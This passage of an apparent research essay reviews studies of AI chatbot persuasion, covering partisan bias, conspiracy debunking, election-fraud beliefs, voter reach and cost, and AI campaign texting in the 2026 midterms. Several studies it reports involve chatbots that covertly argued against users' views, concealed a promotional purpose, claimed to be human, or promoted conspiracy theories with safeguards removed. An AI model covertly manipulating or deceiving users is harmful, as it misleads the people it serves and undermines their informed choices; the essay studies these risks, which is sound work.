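- z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives 0, 60% gives 0.25 and 80% gives 0.84, while 40% and 20% give −0.25 and −0.84.

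The first number, d', measures discernment, and it is zero for someone who accepts true and false claims equally often. The second, c, measures the threshold. It is negative for a person who accepts claims easily and positive for a person who is hard to convince. Suppose a partisan judges claims as follows:

| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that suit their party | 80% | 40% | 1.1 | −0.29 |
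| Unwelcome claims | 60% | 20% | 1.1 | +0.29 |

Discernment is the same in both rows, so a researcher who looks only at d' would find no partisan bias. But the threshold shifts by 0.58, so this person believes twice as many welcome falsehoods as unwelcome ones. Both sides of the debate can be right because they measure different things.

Reflection could improve discernment without changing partisan bias. A more thoughtful partisan might accept 87% of true and 29% of false claims that suit their party. For unwelcome claims, the figures might be 71% and 13%. Their discernment (d') is much better, at about 1.7, but their thresholds for welcome and unwelcome claims are still −0.29 and +0.29. When Batailler and colleagues reanalysed existing headline data, they found partisan bias in the threshold, while cognitive reflection was associated mainly with better discernment.

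Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, review later work that splits judgements into discernment, a general readiness to believe things, and "myside bias", which is a readiness to believe things that fit one's views. In the table above, the general readiness is zero because the two thresholds average to zero, and the myside bias is the 0.58 gap between them.

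In *The Psychology of Fake News*, Pennycook and Rand (2021) accept that discernment and overall belief are different, but they think discernment, rather than overall belief, explains why people fall for fake news. They point out that belief usually depends more on whether a headline is true than on which party it suits. The invented partisan also accepts more unwelcome truths (60%) than welcome falsehoods (40%).

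They also object that a shifted threshold needn't come from a motive, and the formula supports this. Someone who cares only about being right might expect 58% of claims that suit their party to be true, but only 42% of unwelcome ones. With a d' of 1.1, they would expect to get the most answers right by using thresholds of about −0.29 for welcome claims and +0.29 for unwelcome ones. This fairly small difference in priors is enough to produce the whole shift.

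The critics' measure still matters for persuasion, whatever causes the shift. Headline studies show participants equal numbers of true and false claims for each side, but a chatbot built to persuade argues for only one side. If it makes ten false claims, the invented partisan will believe four if the claims favour their party and two if they don't, and we can't predict this difference from discernment alone.

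### Predictions for a persuasive chatbot

Neither Kahan's experiment nor the headline studies involved a chatbot, but the two accounts have different implications for one.

| | If lack of reflection is the main problem | If partisan bias is the main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Who moves most | People who have given the claim little thought | People whose party has little at stake |
| Accurate facts against a party's position | Work if the evidence is good | Work poorly on beliefs central to the party |
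| Reflective people who hear a sound but unwelcome argument | Move further than others | Move less, because they can think of objections |
| Reflective people who hear a misleading but welcome argument | Move less than others | Move as far as others or further |

The last two rows are the most useful for telling theories apart, because many other theories also imply that good evidence persuades people. Testing them requires a measure of reflection, and testing the last row also requires a chatbot that argues for falsehoods. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a chatbot can be persuasive, but most of the evidence on committed believers comes from chatbots that told the truth.

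### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) started this line of research with the experiment in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. Conspiracy theories are a hard case for the lazy thinking account because psychologists have often explained belief in them by needs and motives, such as wanting certainty or wanting to feel special.

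Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Those who gave a rating above 50 then had three rounds of conversation with the same model, lasting about eight minutes. With a random 60% of them, the AI tried to refute the theory by responding to the evidence they had given. The rest talked with it about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs.

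Belief fell further among people who discussed their theory with the AI than in the control group, by 16.8 points in the first study and 12.3 points in the second. In the first study, 27% of believers had dropped below 50 after the conversation, compared with 2% of the control group. The effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated all but one of them true.

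Belief also fell in theories linked to political party, by 10.6 points for the theory that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election and by 11.8 points for theories about Covid-19. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues later found reductions on another subject tied to people's identities in a study of 1,224 people, *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*.

Around one participant in 80 had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments on mind control. The AI was also instructed to argue against these theories, but belief in them didn't fall. Only about two dozen people were involved and the estimate is very imprecise, but this is what we would expect if the AI's success depended on the facts supporting its argument. Its success doesn't seem to depend on people's attitude to machines. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce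 conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, the conversations also worked when participants thought they were talking to a person.

Some of the results fit the bias account better. Among people who rated their theory as extremely important to their view of the world, the effect was only 5.8 points. People who trusted AI and institutions changed their beliefs more than those who didn't. Most believers still scored above 50 after the conversation, so the evidence weakened their belief but did not eliminate it. Costello and colleagues accept that needs and motives may play some part.

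These figures come from the original version of the paper, before its data were corrected. *Science* published an expression of concern in 2026 after the researchers found that they had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that faulty code had added stray rows to the public data. Phelan reported in *Editorial Expression of Concern* that the corrected results matched the originals in direction, significance and approximate size. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released the corrected data, which covered 748 people in the first study and 1,346 in the second and still showed belief falling by about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the findings in two experiments of their own.

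### Republicans and the 2020 election

Belief that the 2020 election was stolen is a better test of partisan bias than most conspiracy theories, because it has become part of Republican identity. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of election fraud, recruited shortly before the 2024 election. In both, an AI responded with evidence to each person's own claim. In the first, another version of the AI also tailored its arguments to the person's values. A third version told people that they were wrong and was instructed not to give reasons. The second experiment added a control group who talked about cats and dogs.

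Participants rated the likelihood that fraud had changed the result, from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, the evidence lowered this rating by 3.7 points compared with the bare contradiction, and in the second, by 3.6 points compared with the chat about pets. Both effects are about a third of the 10.6 points that Costello and colleagues found for theories about the same election. Inattention may explain some of the difference, because the participants came from Lucid, a survey company whose respondents tend to be less attentive. But Costello and colleagues also used Lucid for an extra study and found an effect of 11 points across all theories, so partisan resistance to changing this belief probably explains some of it too.

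It isn't clear that evidence was what changed people's minds. In the second experiment, contradiction without evidence lowered belief in a stolen election by 2.3 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from both zero and the 3.6-point drop with evidence. In the preregistered analysis, contradiction did slightly better than evidence (3.3 points against 2.8). Evidence had a clearer advantage on a second question, about the particular claim each person had made. It reduced confidence in that claim by 4.4 points, while contradiction didn't reduce it. So a Republican might stop believing a story about suitcases of ballots but still think the election was stolen.

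The abstract of *Dialogues on Democracy* reports that the firmest deniers moved the most, which would support the lazy account, but the tests in the supplement mostly don't support the abstract's claim. Hopkins and colleagues write there that the effect of the conversations did not depend on people's initial beliefs. In one test from the first experiment, however, the effect of evidence shrank by 1.4 points for every 10 points of firmer denial, the opposite of the pattern in the abstract.

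The supplement also compares "die-hards" with everyone else:

| Fall due to evidence | Die-hards | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a stolen election, first experiment | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Belief in a stolen election, second experiment | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Confidence in own claim, first experiment | 6.2 | 2.8 |
| Confidence in own claim, second experiment | 2.9 | 5.2 |

The die-hards moved further in three of the four comparisons, but chance could easily explain all of these differences. There are also signs of regression to the mean. In the second experiment, die-hards who had chatted about pets ended at about 97 out of 100 for confidence in their claim. If they all started at 100, as the regression suggests, they lost nearly 3 points without discussing the election. A cautious reading is that die-hards moved about as far as other deniers. Even that counts against the strongest version of the biased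 account, under which they should hardly have moved.

A longer session with more evidence had a much larger effect. In *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues, 2026), researchers gave 871 Republicans a course of about 24 short modules in the four days before the 2024 election. The treatment group learned about subjects such as how officials keep track of ballots and whether non-citizens had voted in 2020. The control group learned about the three branches of government. Both groups had an AI tutor to explain the material, and the researchers paid participants for learning the facts but not for changing their minds.

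Confidence in American elections rose by 9.6 points on a 100-point scale across the whole group, and by 14.7 points among those who began below the midpoint. Confidence in the 2020 election rose by similar amounts. In earlier studies, short fact-checks had failed to shift Republicans' general confidence in elections, and many researchers blamed motivated reasoning. Stagnaro and colleagues suggest that the corrections may instead have been too weak.

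They also found that the more participants knew about politics beforehand, the further they moved towards the evidence. Political knowledge was the only trait that consistently made a difference. On Kahan's account, politically knowledgeable Republicans should have been best able to resist the evidence, because they would have had the most objections ready. Knowledge isn't the same as reflection, and knowledgeable people may just have learned more from the course, but this result is the opposite of what Kahan and colleagues found with the gun tables.

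### Only people who sat through the argument

All these participants were paid to take a survey, and the researchers showed them the evidence. Costello and colleagues also turned away people who failed a short writing test. Someone who spends eight minutes discussing the collapse of the Twin Towers with a well-informed opponent has to reflect on it. The experiments therefore show that reflecting on good evidence can weaken a false belief, as the lazy account predicts, but they don't show that people came to hold the belief through lack of reflection. A person may adopt a claim because it suits their party and later give it up because the evidence against it is good.

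The experiments may also remove the main way partisan bias protects beliefs, which is by leading people to avoid opposing arguments. A loyal Republican who would lose an argument about the 2020 election can close the chat window or never open it. Costello and colleagues think it unlikely that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to a debunking chatbot, and people who never receive a message can't be persuaded by it, however reflective they are. Even some paid participants seemed to avoid the argument. In the first experiment by Hopkins and colleagues, 15% of people assigned to discuss the evidence in a chat window dropped out, compared with 7% of those whom the chatbot merely contradicted. The estimated effect hardly changed when the researchers assumed that everyone who left had kept their original view, but more people might leave outside a survey, where they aren't paid to stay.

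## Attention and exposure outside the survey

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller split persuasion into two steps. People first receive a message, meaning they come across it and take it in, and then they accept or reject it. The chance that a message persuades someone is the chance that they receive it multiplied by the chance that they accept it once they have. If 2% of voters read a leaflet and it persuades 10% of those readers, it persuades one voter in 500.

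Most AI persuasion experiments measure only the second step, because researchers pay people to have the conversation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, call this "enforced exposure". It raises the average effect, and it can also change which people look easiest to persuade. On Zaller's account, people who follow politics closely receive more messages but are better at rejecting unwelcome ones. These invented figures show what follows:

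| Interest in politics | Receive the message | Accept it if received | Persuaded outside a survey | Persuaded in a paid study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80% | 5% | 4% | 5% |
| Moderate | 40% | 15% | 6% | 15% |
| None | 5% | 30% | 1.5% | 30% |

People with no interest in politics are the most persuadable group in the paid study but the least persuadable outside it, because hardly any political messages reach them there.

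### Attention inside a study

Even paid participants vary in how much they take in, as well as in how carefully they reflect on it. Suppose a conversation moves attentive people by 10 points and inattentive people not at all. If 30% of the sample is inattentive, the average persuasive effect is 7 points. If the researchers first remove inattentive people with a screening question, the average effect is 10 points.

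Both numbers are correct, each for a different audience, as long as researchers screen participants before random assignment. If they instead drop people for ignoring the chatbot, they remove careless people from the treatment group but leave similar people in the control group, so the two groups are no longer comparable.

Many studies also set rules for the length of the conversation. Orchinik and Rand required at least three exchanges, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used conversations of two to six turns. People who are free to leave often leave sooner. When Chen, Kalla and colleagues advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered people $1 to talk with it, 102 people typed at least one statement, but 29 of them stopped after the first. In the same researchers' survey experiments, the median participant wrote four times.

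How much this matters depends on how much people need to read before they change their minds. In *Just the Facts*, asking the AI to be as brief as possible cut its side of the conversation from an average of 1,226 words to 588, without detectably weakening the effect. Telling the AI to persuade without evidence did weaken the effect, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. A short message with facts may be enough, although the brief version still made about 18 claims per conversation, far more than fit in a text message.

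Evidence also suggests that AI's persuasive advantage over people depends on how much it can write. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) slowed the AI to human speed and limited it to messages of human length. Skilled human persuaders who had received coaching could then match it. If AI persuades better because it supplies more information, its advantage should shrink where people read only a line or two.

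### Being offered a conversation and having one

Outside a survey, a campaign can only offer people a conversation. The effect of the offer is the average change among everyone who gets it, including those who ignore it. Statisticians call this the intention-to-treat effect. If the offer does nothing by itself and nobody else has the conversation, then:

effect of the offer = share who talk × effect on those who talk

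Suppose a city invites 10,000 residents to discuss a traffic charge with a chatbot. One hundred accept, and the conversation raises support among them by 10 percentage points. The charge gains 10 supporters, so the offer raises support among all those invited by 0.1 percentage points.

The effect of offering a conversation and the effect of having one are nearly the same in a paid study, because almost everyone assigned to talk does so. They differ more when people drop out. If researchers assume that everyone who left kept their original opinion, they are estimating something close to the effect of the offer.

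Comparing the 100 residents who talked with the 9,900 who didn't would be misleading, because people who accept such an invitation may already be more open to the idea. A fair comparison needs a random group who never got the invitation, but the difference would be very hard to detect. A simple experiment would need roughly 4 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 percentage points. Researchers can avoid this problem by waiting until people have agreed to talk and only then assigning them to a persuasive or an unrelated conversation. This design measures the effect on people who are willing to talk, but not how many people are willing.

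### What a persuaded voter costs

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* tries to estimate the cost of each of Zaller's two steps. In December 2024, Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 5,198 people on Prolific to one of several groups. Some watched a three-minute video in which a teacher argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that state residents pay. Others discussed the same policy with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a control group watched an unrelated video.

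The teacher and the chatbot each raised support by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained five weeks later. A second experiment compared a newer Claude model with real campaign video adverts, 30 to 60 seconds long, on three issues. Again, the chatbot was no more persuasive than the videos.

The researchers then looked for people to talk to outside the survey. They spent $199.74 on Meta adverts inviting people to chat, which produced 55 conversations. The cost per persuaded voter follows in three steps:

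1. The adverts cost $3.63 per conversation ($199.74 / 55).
2. Running the model added about 5 cents, making $3.68.
3. If the conversation has a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, it takes 20 conversations to gain one voter. Twenty times $3.68 is about $74.

Offering people $1 to talk brought the cost down to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific brought it down to $48.

For comparison, the researchers estimated the cost of persuading voters with YouTube adverts that viewers can't skip. Political practitioners put the price at $50 per thousand views, or 5 cents each. But YouTube viewers are less attentive than the survey participants, who had to watch the video and were told to concentrate. The researchers therefore assumed that the adverts would have only 1% of the effect measured in the survey. An effect of 5 percentage points in the survey would be 0.05 points on YouTube, so gaining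 one voter would take 2,000 views and cost $100.

The 1% came from a survey of 12 academics and campaign practitioners. Their median estimate was that 14% of the effect would survive, and individual answers ranged from 1% to 60%. Chen and colleagues chose the lowest answer because campaigns often have minimal effects in the real world and experts tend to be overconfident about persuasion. They made no such reduction for the chatbot. The choice matters a great deal:

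| Share of the survey effect that survives | Cost per voter, video adverts | Cost per voter, chatbot found through unpaid Meta adverts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $7,360 |
| 14% | $7 | $526 |
| 60% | $1.67 | $123 |
| 100% | $1 | $74 |

The published comparison uses the top row for adverts and the bottom row for the chatbot. If the median expert is right that 14% of the adverts' survey effect survives, adverts cost about $7 per voter, which reverses the published ranking even if the chatbot's whole effect survives. Adverts are cheaper than this chatbot if more than about 1.4% of their survey effect survives. They are also cheaper at 1% if we use the price in Google's own data, $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views, which works out to $5 to $16 per voter.

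Discounting the chatbot less than the adverts is reasonable, because someone who has clicked on an invitation and started typing is paying attention, whereas someone waiting for a YouTube video to start may be looking at something else. But a discount of zero is hard to defend. Chen and colleagues compared the transcripts and found that the people they recruited on Prolific were more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than those who came through Meta. If the chatbot kept only 74% of its effect, its cost would reach $100 and the published ranking would be a tie.

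One assumption favours the adverts. The lasting effect of 5 percentage points came from the three-minute video, and a shorter advert might fade faster.

The lopsided discounts make more sense given the researchers' aim, which was to find out whether chatbots could be a much greater threat than ordinary campaigning. They call the calculation a bounding exercise, and assumptions that favor the chatbot suit that purpose because they make the reassuring conclusion safer. But the figures are a poor guide to which method is cheaper, and readers can easily mistake them for one. Simon, for example, cites the published version's range of $48 to $75 to support the view that persuasion is now, at least in theory, "dirt cheap".

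According to *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), in survey experiments newer models move opinion more than campaign adverts do. But even a chatbot five times as persuasive as the one in the cost calculation would cost about $15 per voter, compared with $7 for adverts.

The small number of people who respond is a bigger obstacle than cost. The Meta advert that offered $1 reached 8,253 people and led to 73 conversations in which the person typed at least two statements, a rate of 0.9%. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing it to 130 million Americans, about half of all adults, would gain 57,000 votes. That is about one vote per 2,300 people reached, slightly worse than the one per 2,000 they assumed for a YouTube advert with 1% of the effect it had in the survey. They add that 57,000 may be too high, since people are more likely to respond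 to a university than to a campaign.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

A chatbot that people already use can reach them without adverts. Kalla tested this possibility in a field experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group got a custom-built chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second got the same chatbot without the secret persuasion. The third also got this unmodified version, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

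The covert chatbot shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (about 1 percentage point), compared with 0.36 (about 21 points) for the single open conversation.

The measured effect was small, and the experiment is unlikely to have missed a large one. By a rough calculation, if the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.085 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions might reduce that to around 0.05. The covert chatbot's true effect could therefore be zero, or two or three times the measured effect, but not close to 0.36.

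The reason for the gap is less certain, but people may have received very little argument. The 0.034 is an average over everyone who was given the covert chatbot, including anyone who never mentioned the policy, so it is closer to the effect of being offered the argument than of hearing it. If only one person in ten raised the topic, those people would have moved by an average of 0.34 standard deviations, almost as far as people in the open conversation. But if everyone raised it every week, they must have heard a good deal of argument and hardly moved.

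The covert style may also have been weaker, because a chatbot that has to hide its purpose can't argue very forcefully. In a shopping experiment reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), about 61% of people chose a sponsored product when the chatbot was free to promote it in any way. The share fell to 40.7% when the researchers told the chatbot to conceal what it was doing.

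This can be consistent with Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's finding that persuasion falls by half when people learn of a chatbot's persuasive purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr changed what people knew without changing the chatbot's arguments, whereas the shopping experiment changed how the chatbot behaved. Secrecy can make an already strong argument more persuasive, but it can reduce persuasion overall if the chatbot has to be subtle to maintain it.

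Real resistance is the least convincing explanation. The people who had the open conversation had spent eight weeks with an ordinary chatbot, and a single discussion then moved them a long way on the same policy, so their views on it were evidently not fixed.

Tomaino (2026) reports in *From People to Prompts* that people may resist AI less than they resist other people. Participants debated matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade a machine. This result may not apply to politics, where people have more at stake. Chen and colleagues found no difference in how persuasive Claude was when it said it was an AI and when it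 claimed to be human.

The effects of early conversations may also have faded before the final survey. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of a short article or video clip can last up to a week. They concluded that detecting whether repeated exposures have a cumulative effect would take an unrealistic number of respondents. An argument that a chatbot made only in the second week might have little remaining effect by the eighth.

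The implications for persuasion risk depend on how often the topic came up. If it rarely did, the result is reassuring about chatbots that wait for users to raise the topic, but it provides little evidence about chatbots that steer conversations towards it. If the topic came up often and the gentle approach failed, covert persuasion through everyday chat looks weak in general. Kalla's conclusion holds in both cases. Because chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations, experiments that assign people to such conversations probably overstate the risk to democracies.

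### Reach varies more than persuasiveness

The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that the number of people who see a message varies far more than how well it works on each of them. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but highly persuasive messages are rarely more persuasive than average ones by that large a factor.

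Suppose a typical post reaches 10,000 people and persuades one in 1,000, or 10 people. Making the post three times as persuasive raises the total to 30, while showing the original post to a million people raises it to 1,000. On this view, an AI that writes better arguments matters less than a recommendation system or a celebrity that can show mediocre ones to far more people.

The argument is strongest for posts and adverts, which take little of anyone's time. The effects of conversations vary more. Kalla's open conversation was ten to twenty times as effective as eight weeks of covert argument, and ratios that large are rare according to the essay. But people have to agree to an open conversation, so it is likely to reach fewer of them.

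Advertising can also involve a trade-off between reach and persuasiveness. Tucker (2012) estimated in *Ad Virality and Ad Persuasiveness* that online video adverts were about 10% less persuasive for every extra million views they received. The wider reach more than made up for this until an advert reached three or four million views. Beyond that, gaining more views at the expense of persuasiveness reduced the advert's total effect.

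The argument also assumes that each persuaded person matters about equally. A chatbot could change a law by persuading 30 members of a parliament, or do terrible harm by talking one person into violence, while reaching almost no one. The argument applies to mass opinion, the subject named in its title, and is not a reason to worry less about targeted persuasion.

*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI and politics as a whole. It predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news however much AI they use, and that AI will tend to reinforce existing patterns of exposure. It makes an exception for governments that control how AI is developed, since they could build their preferred account of events into the technology. Such a government wouldn't have to compete for attention.

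### AI campaign texts in the 2026 midterms

During the American midterm elections of November 2026, campaigns could try chatbots on voters who were not paid to listen. *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (CBS News, 2026) describes how some campaigns gave language models approved material and had them text voters. The systems could hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what people cared about and sometimes trying to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used one of these systems but described feeling "personally pretty against AI".

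Several figures on how voters responded are now public:

| Campaign or experiment | People or texts | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advert offering $1 (Chen and colleagues) | 8,253 people | 73 conversations (0.9%) |
| Wisconsin Supreme Court race | Over 1 million voters | Over 10,000 conversations (about 1%) |
| Vector Political, a texting company | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 conversations (0.8% to 1.2%) |
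| One midterm campaign | Number not public | 1.7% of voters replied |

The Wisconsin figures come from KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*. A Democratic-aligned group hired the company Convos to text voters on behalf of Chris Taylor, who won easily. According to Wisconsin Public Radio, the chatbot introduced itself as a virtual assistant and targeted voters identified as undecided.

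Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector Political, gave a higher response rate in WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. He said 5% to 10% of people reply, and 10% to 20% of those exchange ten texts or more. Santalucia sells the service, so his figures may be optimistic. They could also fit a rate of about one conversation per hundred texts, if the company texts people several times or doesn't count a reply such as "stop" as a conversation.

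Tadepalli cites the 1.7% figure and adds that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is between 0.2% and 0.3% of the voters the campaign targeted.

With a response rate of 1%, even a very persuasive chatbot gains few votes. If it texts a million people, 10,000 talk to it. An effect of 5 percentage points, which Chen and colleagues used, would gain it 500 votes, and the 21-point effect from Kalla's open conversation would gain it 2,100. The second figure is generous because Kalla's effect was on opinions about a policy, measured soon after the conversation, and votes for candidates are harder to change.

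These calculations leave out people who read the text message but didn't reply. A message praising a candidate's record probably has some effect even without a conversation. Undecided voters may also be easier to persuade than the average survey participant. Even so, a smaller share of people have the conversation than in an experiment, where nearly everyone does.

AI texting may still be worth paying for even if few people engage, because a chatbot can answer thousands of people at once and 500 votes can decide a close local race. In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), David Rand, who helped run Lin and colleagues' experiments on voters in three countries, calls getting people to engage a high bar but has little doubt that chatbots will become more important in campaigns.

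### What election results can reveal

Tadepalli goes further and argues that there is no sign of AI persuasion outside experiments. If persuasion technology were as powerful as the experiments suggest, and every campaign could buy it, its effects should show up in election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts in the midterms, about 90% of it by Republicans, who lost badly. If the adverts had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but in key races Democrats beat theirs by about four points.

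This is reasonable evidence against a very large effect. If AI adverts could reliably win over one voter in ten, the side that bought nearly all of them would probably not have fallen short of expectations. It is weak evidence about smaller effects. In a state where 2 million people vote, the 500 votes from the texting example are 0.025% of the total. The polls missed by about 160 times as much, for reasons that may have had nothing to do with AI.

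Most of the money also went on AI-generated videos, while the experiments test chatbots that answer a voter's objections one by one. AI mainly makes videos cheaper to produce, so their failure to win an election is weak evidence of how persuasive a chatbot would be.

The comparison with polls also misses any persuasion that happened early enough for pollsters to notice, because voters whom an advert won over in September would already have told pollsters so in October. Nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the adverts. Campaigns often turn to new methods when they are losing. Parsi was a Democrat in a heavily Republican state, so a defeat there would not be evidence that the chatbot had failed.

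Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. OpenAI's first report on them described five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. This fits the argument about exposure, since the operations could produce plenty of text but couldn't find readers. But these are the operations that OpenAI caught, and one that blended in would be less likely to appear in the report.

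The response rates are better evidence than any of these totals because they measure whether people talk to a chatbot at all, which the experiments don't. They also suggest that the experiments could be right, since a chatbot can be very persuasive to the people who talk with it and still barely affect an election if 99 in 100 people don't.

In the largest British experiments, participants signed up for paid work and the researchers then assigned them an issue at random, so signing up was not evidence of how firmly they held their view of it. Tadepalli's further suggestion, that people who volunteer for a study must not hold their beliefs very strongly, therefore doesn't follow.

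### When voters ask the chatbot

All the methods so far involve a persuader trying to get a voter's attention, but many voters now approach chatbots themselves. Just before the midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that millions of Americans were turning to AI for information about the election, and that some chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong and some were recommending candidates. The article cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults said they used chatbots, and about 42% of those users said they did so to search for information.

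Together these figures imply that about a fifth of adults look things up with a chatbot, compared with about 1% who answer a campaign's texts. Most of their searches presumably have nothing to do with politics. But someone who asks a chatbot how to vote has chosen the topic, wants an answer and will probably read it. They may also be undecided. Both of Zaller's steps are then easier for a chatbot than for a campaign.

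Suppose that 5% of an electorate of 10 million ask a chatbot for voting advice, and that a slanted answer changes the votes of 2% of those who ask. The chatbot would change 10,000 votes. A campaign that texted all 10 million voters would change about 5,000 if 1% responded and 5% of those changed their vote. The chatbot would change twice as many votes even though its answers are less than half as persuasive.

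A slant in a widely used model could also be harder to counter than a campaign. Rival candidates can each hire a texting company, and their efforts will partly cancel out. But if most people who ask AI for advice use the same few models, neither candidate can easily offset a consistent slant in one of them. AI companies and anyone able to put pressure on them are best placed to exploit this.

Chatbots don't give everyone the same answer, though. Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy had 160 ChatGPT users from five US states put the same election questions to their own accounts in the last four days before the midterms. The questions covered the Senate candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for. Each person asked every question twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI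 models then rated every answer for partisan slant.

CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election? Depends on who's asking!* (2026) measured ChatGPT's answers to questions the researchers had chosen, so it can't show how often people ask for advice or whether they follow it. If memory pulls ChatGPT's answers towards what a user already thinks, ChatGPT may strengthen people's commitment more often than it converts them. Tests on a fresh account would then misrepresent what voters are reading.

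Kalla's experiment is the closest test of influence through everyday use, and the small effect it found counts against the more alarming predictions. But its chatbot argued about an economic policy that users happened to mention, perhaps while they were trying to do something else. A voter who asks for a recommendation just before an election is more like the people in Kalla's third group, who had a conversation about the policy itself and whose views shifted about ten times as much.

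## Which belief changes matter

Even a chatbot that reaches many voters does harm only if it changes beliefs that matter. Researchers can judge a change by how large it is, how long it lasts, and whether it alters a choice, leads to action or makes beliefs more accurate. Each standard, used alone, gives the wrong answer in some cases.

### Size

Most persuasion scores measure the average size of a belief change, which can't distinguish a correction from a deception. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello and colleagues asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to an AI that argued either for it or against it. The first of their four experiments had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o with most of its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory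 and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. These are before-and-after changes, as there was no neutral control group.

The two AIs shifted beliefs by about the same amount. But an automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false, so most increases in belief were mistakes and most decreases were improvements. A large shift can therefore be good.

The averages also don't show how far individuals moved. When the AI argued against a theory, 16% of people changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. Small changes were more common when the AI promoted a theory, while more people changed their minds almost completely when it refuted one.

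### Persistence

Persistence is the share of the immediate persuasive effect still present at a later survey.

| Experiment | Time until follow-up | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| British political issues (Hackenburg and colleagues) | One month | 36% and 42% |
| American presidential election (Lin and colleagues) | One month | About a third |
| Immigration, chatbot (Chen and colleagues) | Five weeks | 57% |
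| Immigration, video of a teacher (Chen and colleagues) | Five weeks | 56% |
| Ten British policies, AI (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*) | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| Ten British policies, human persuaders (same study) | 5 to 10 months | 5% |

The British experiments have two figures because the researchers followed up two sets of conversations. The figure for the American election comes from Vargiu and Nai.

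The immigration results look unusually durable on one measure but less so on another. On an average of three questions with a five-point scale, 57% of the chatbot's effect survived (0.206 of 0.363 points). On the yes-or-no question about college fees, only about 38% did (5 of 13 percentage points). By a rough calculation from the standard errors, the 57% could be anywhere from about 40% to 75%. A reasonable reading is that somewhat more than a third of the effect of a political conversation survives for a month. The effect of the teacher's video faded at the same rate as the chatbot's, so there is no sign that reaching a view in conversation makes people hold it for longer.

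In the longest follow-up, in September 2026, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. That is more than I would expect from the earlier studies, because if 40% of an effect survives each month, only about 1% is left after five months. Fading therefore seems to slow down, leaving a small lasting effect, though the studies used different models and issues.

People who skip the follow-up can distort these figures. About a third of participants in the immigration experiment didn't answer the second survey. Suppose a conversation moves half its participants by 20 points and the other half not at all, for an average of 10 points, and all of these changes last. If everyone who didn't move answers the follow-up but only half of those who moved do, the average change among those who answer is 6.7 points, and persistence appears to be 67% when it is 100%.

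Researchers can avoid this error by calculating both effects for the same people, as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* did for the 2,782 who returned. This still doesn't show what happened to the opinions of those who didn't return.

Some participants may also remember their last answer and repeat it to seem consistent, which would make a faded belief look durable. Few people will recall a rating of 72 out of 100 after several months, but some might remember that they came to support a policy. That memory could also affect what they tell a friend or how they vote, so its influence on their answers isn't necessarily measurement error.

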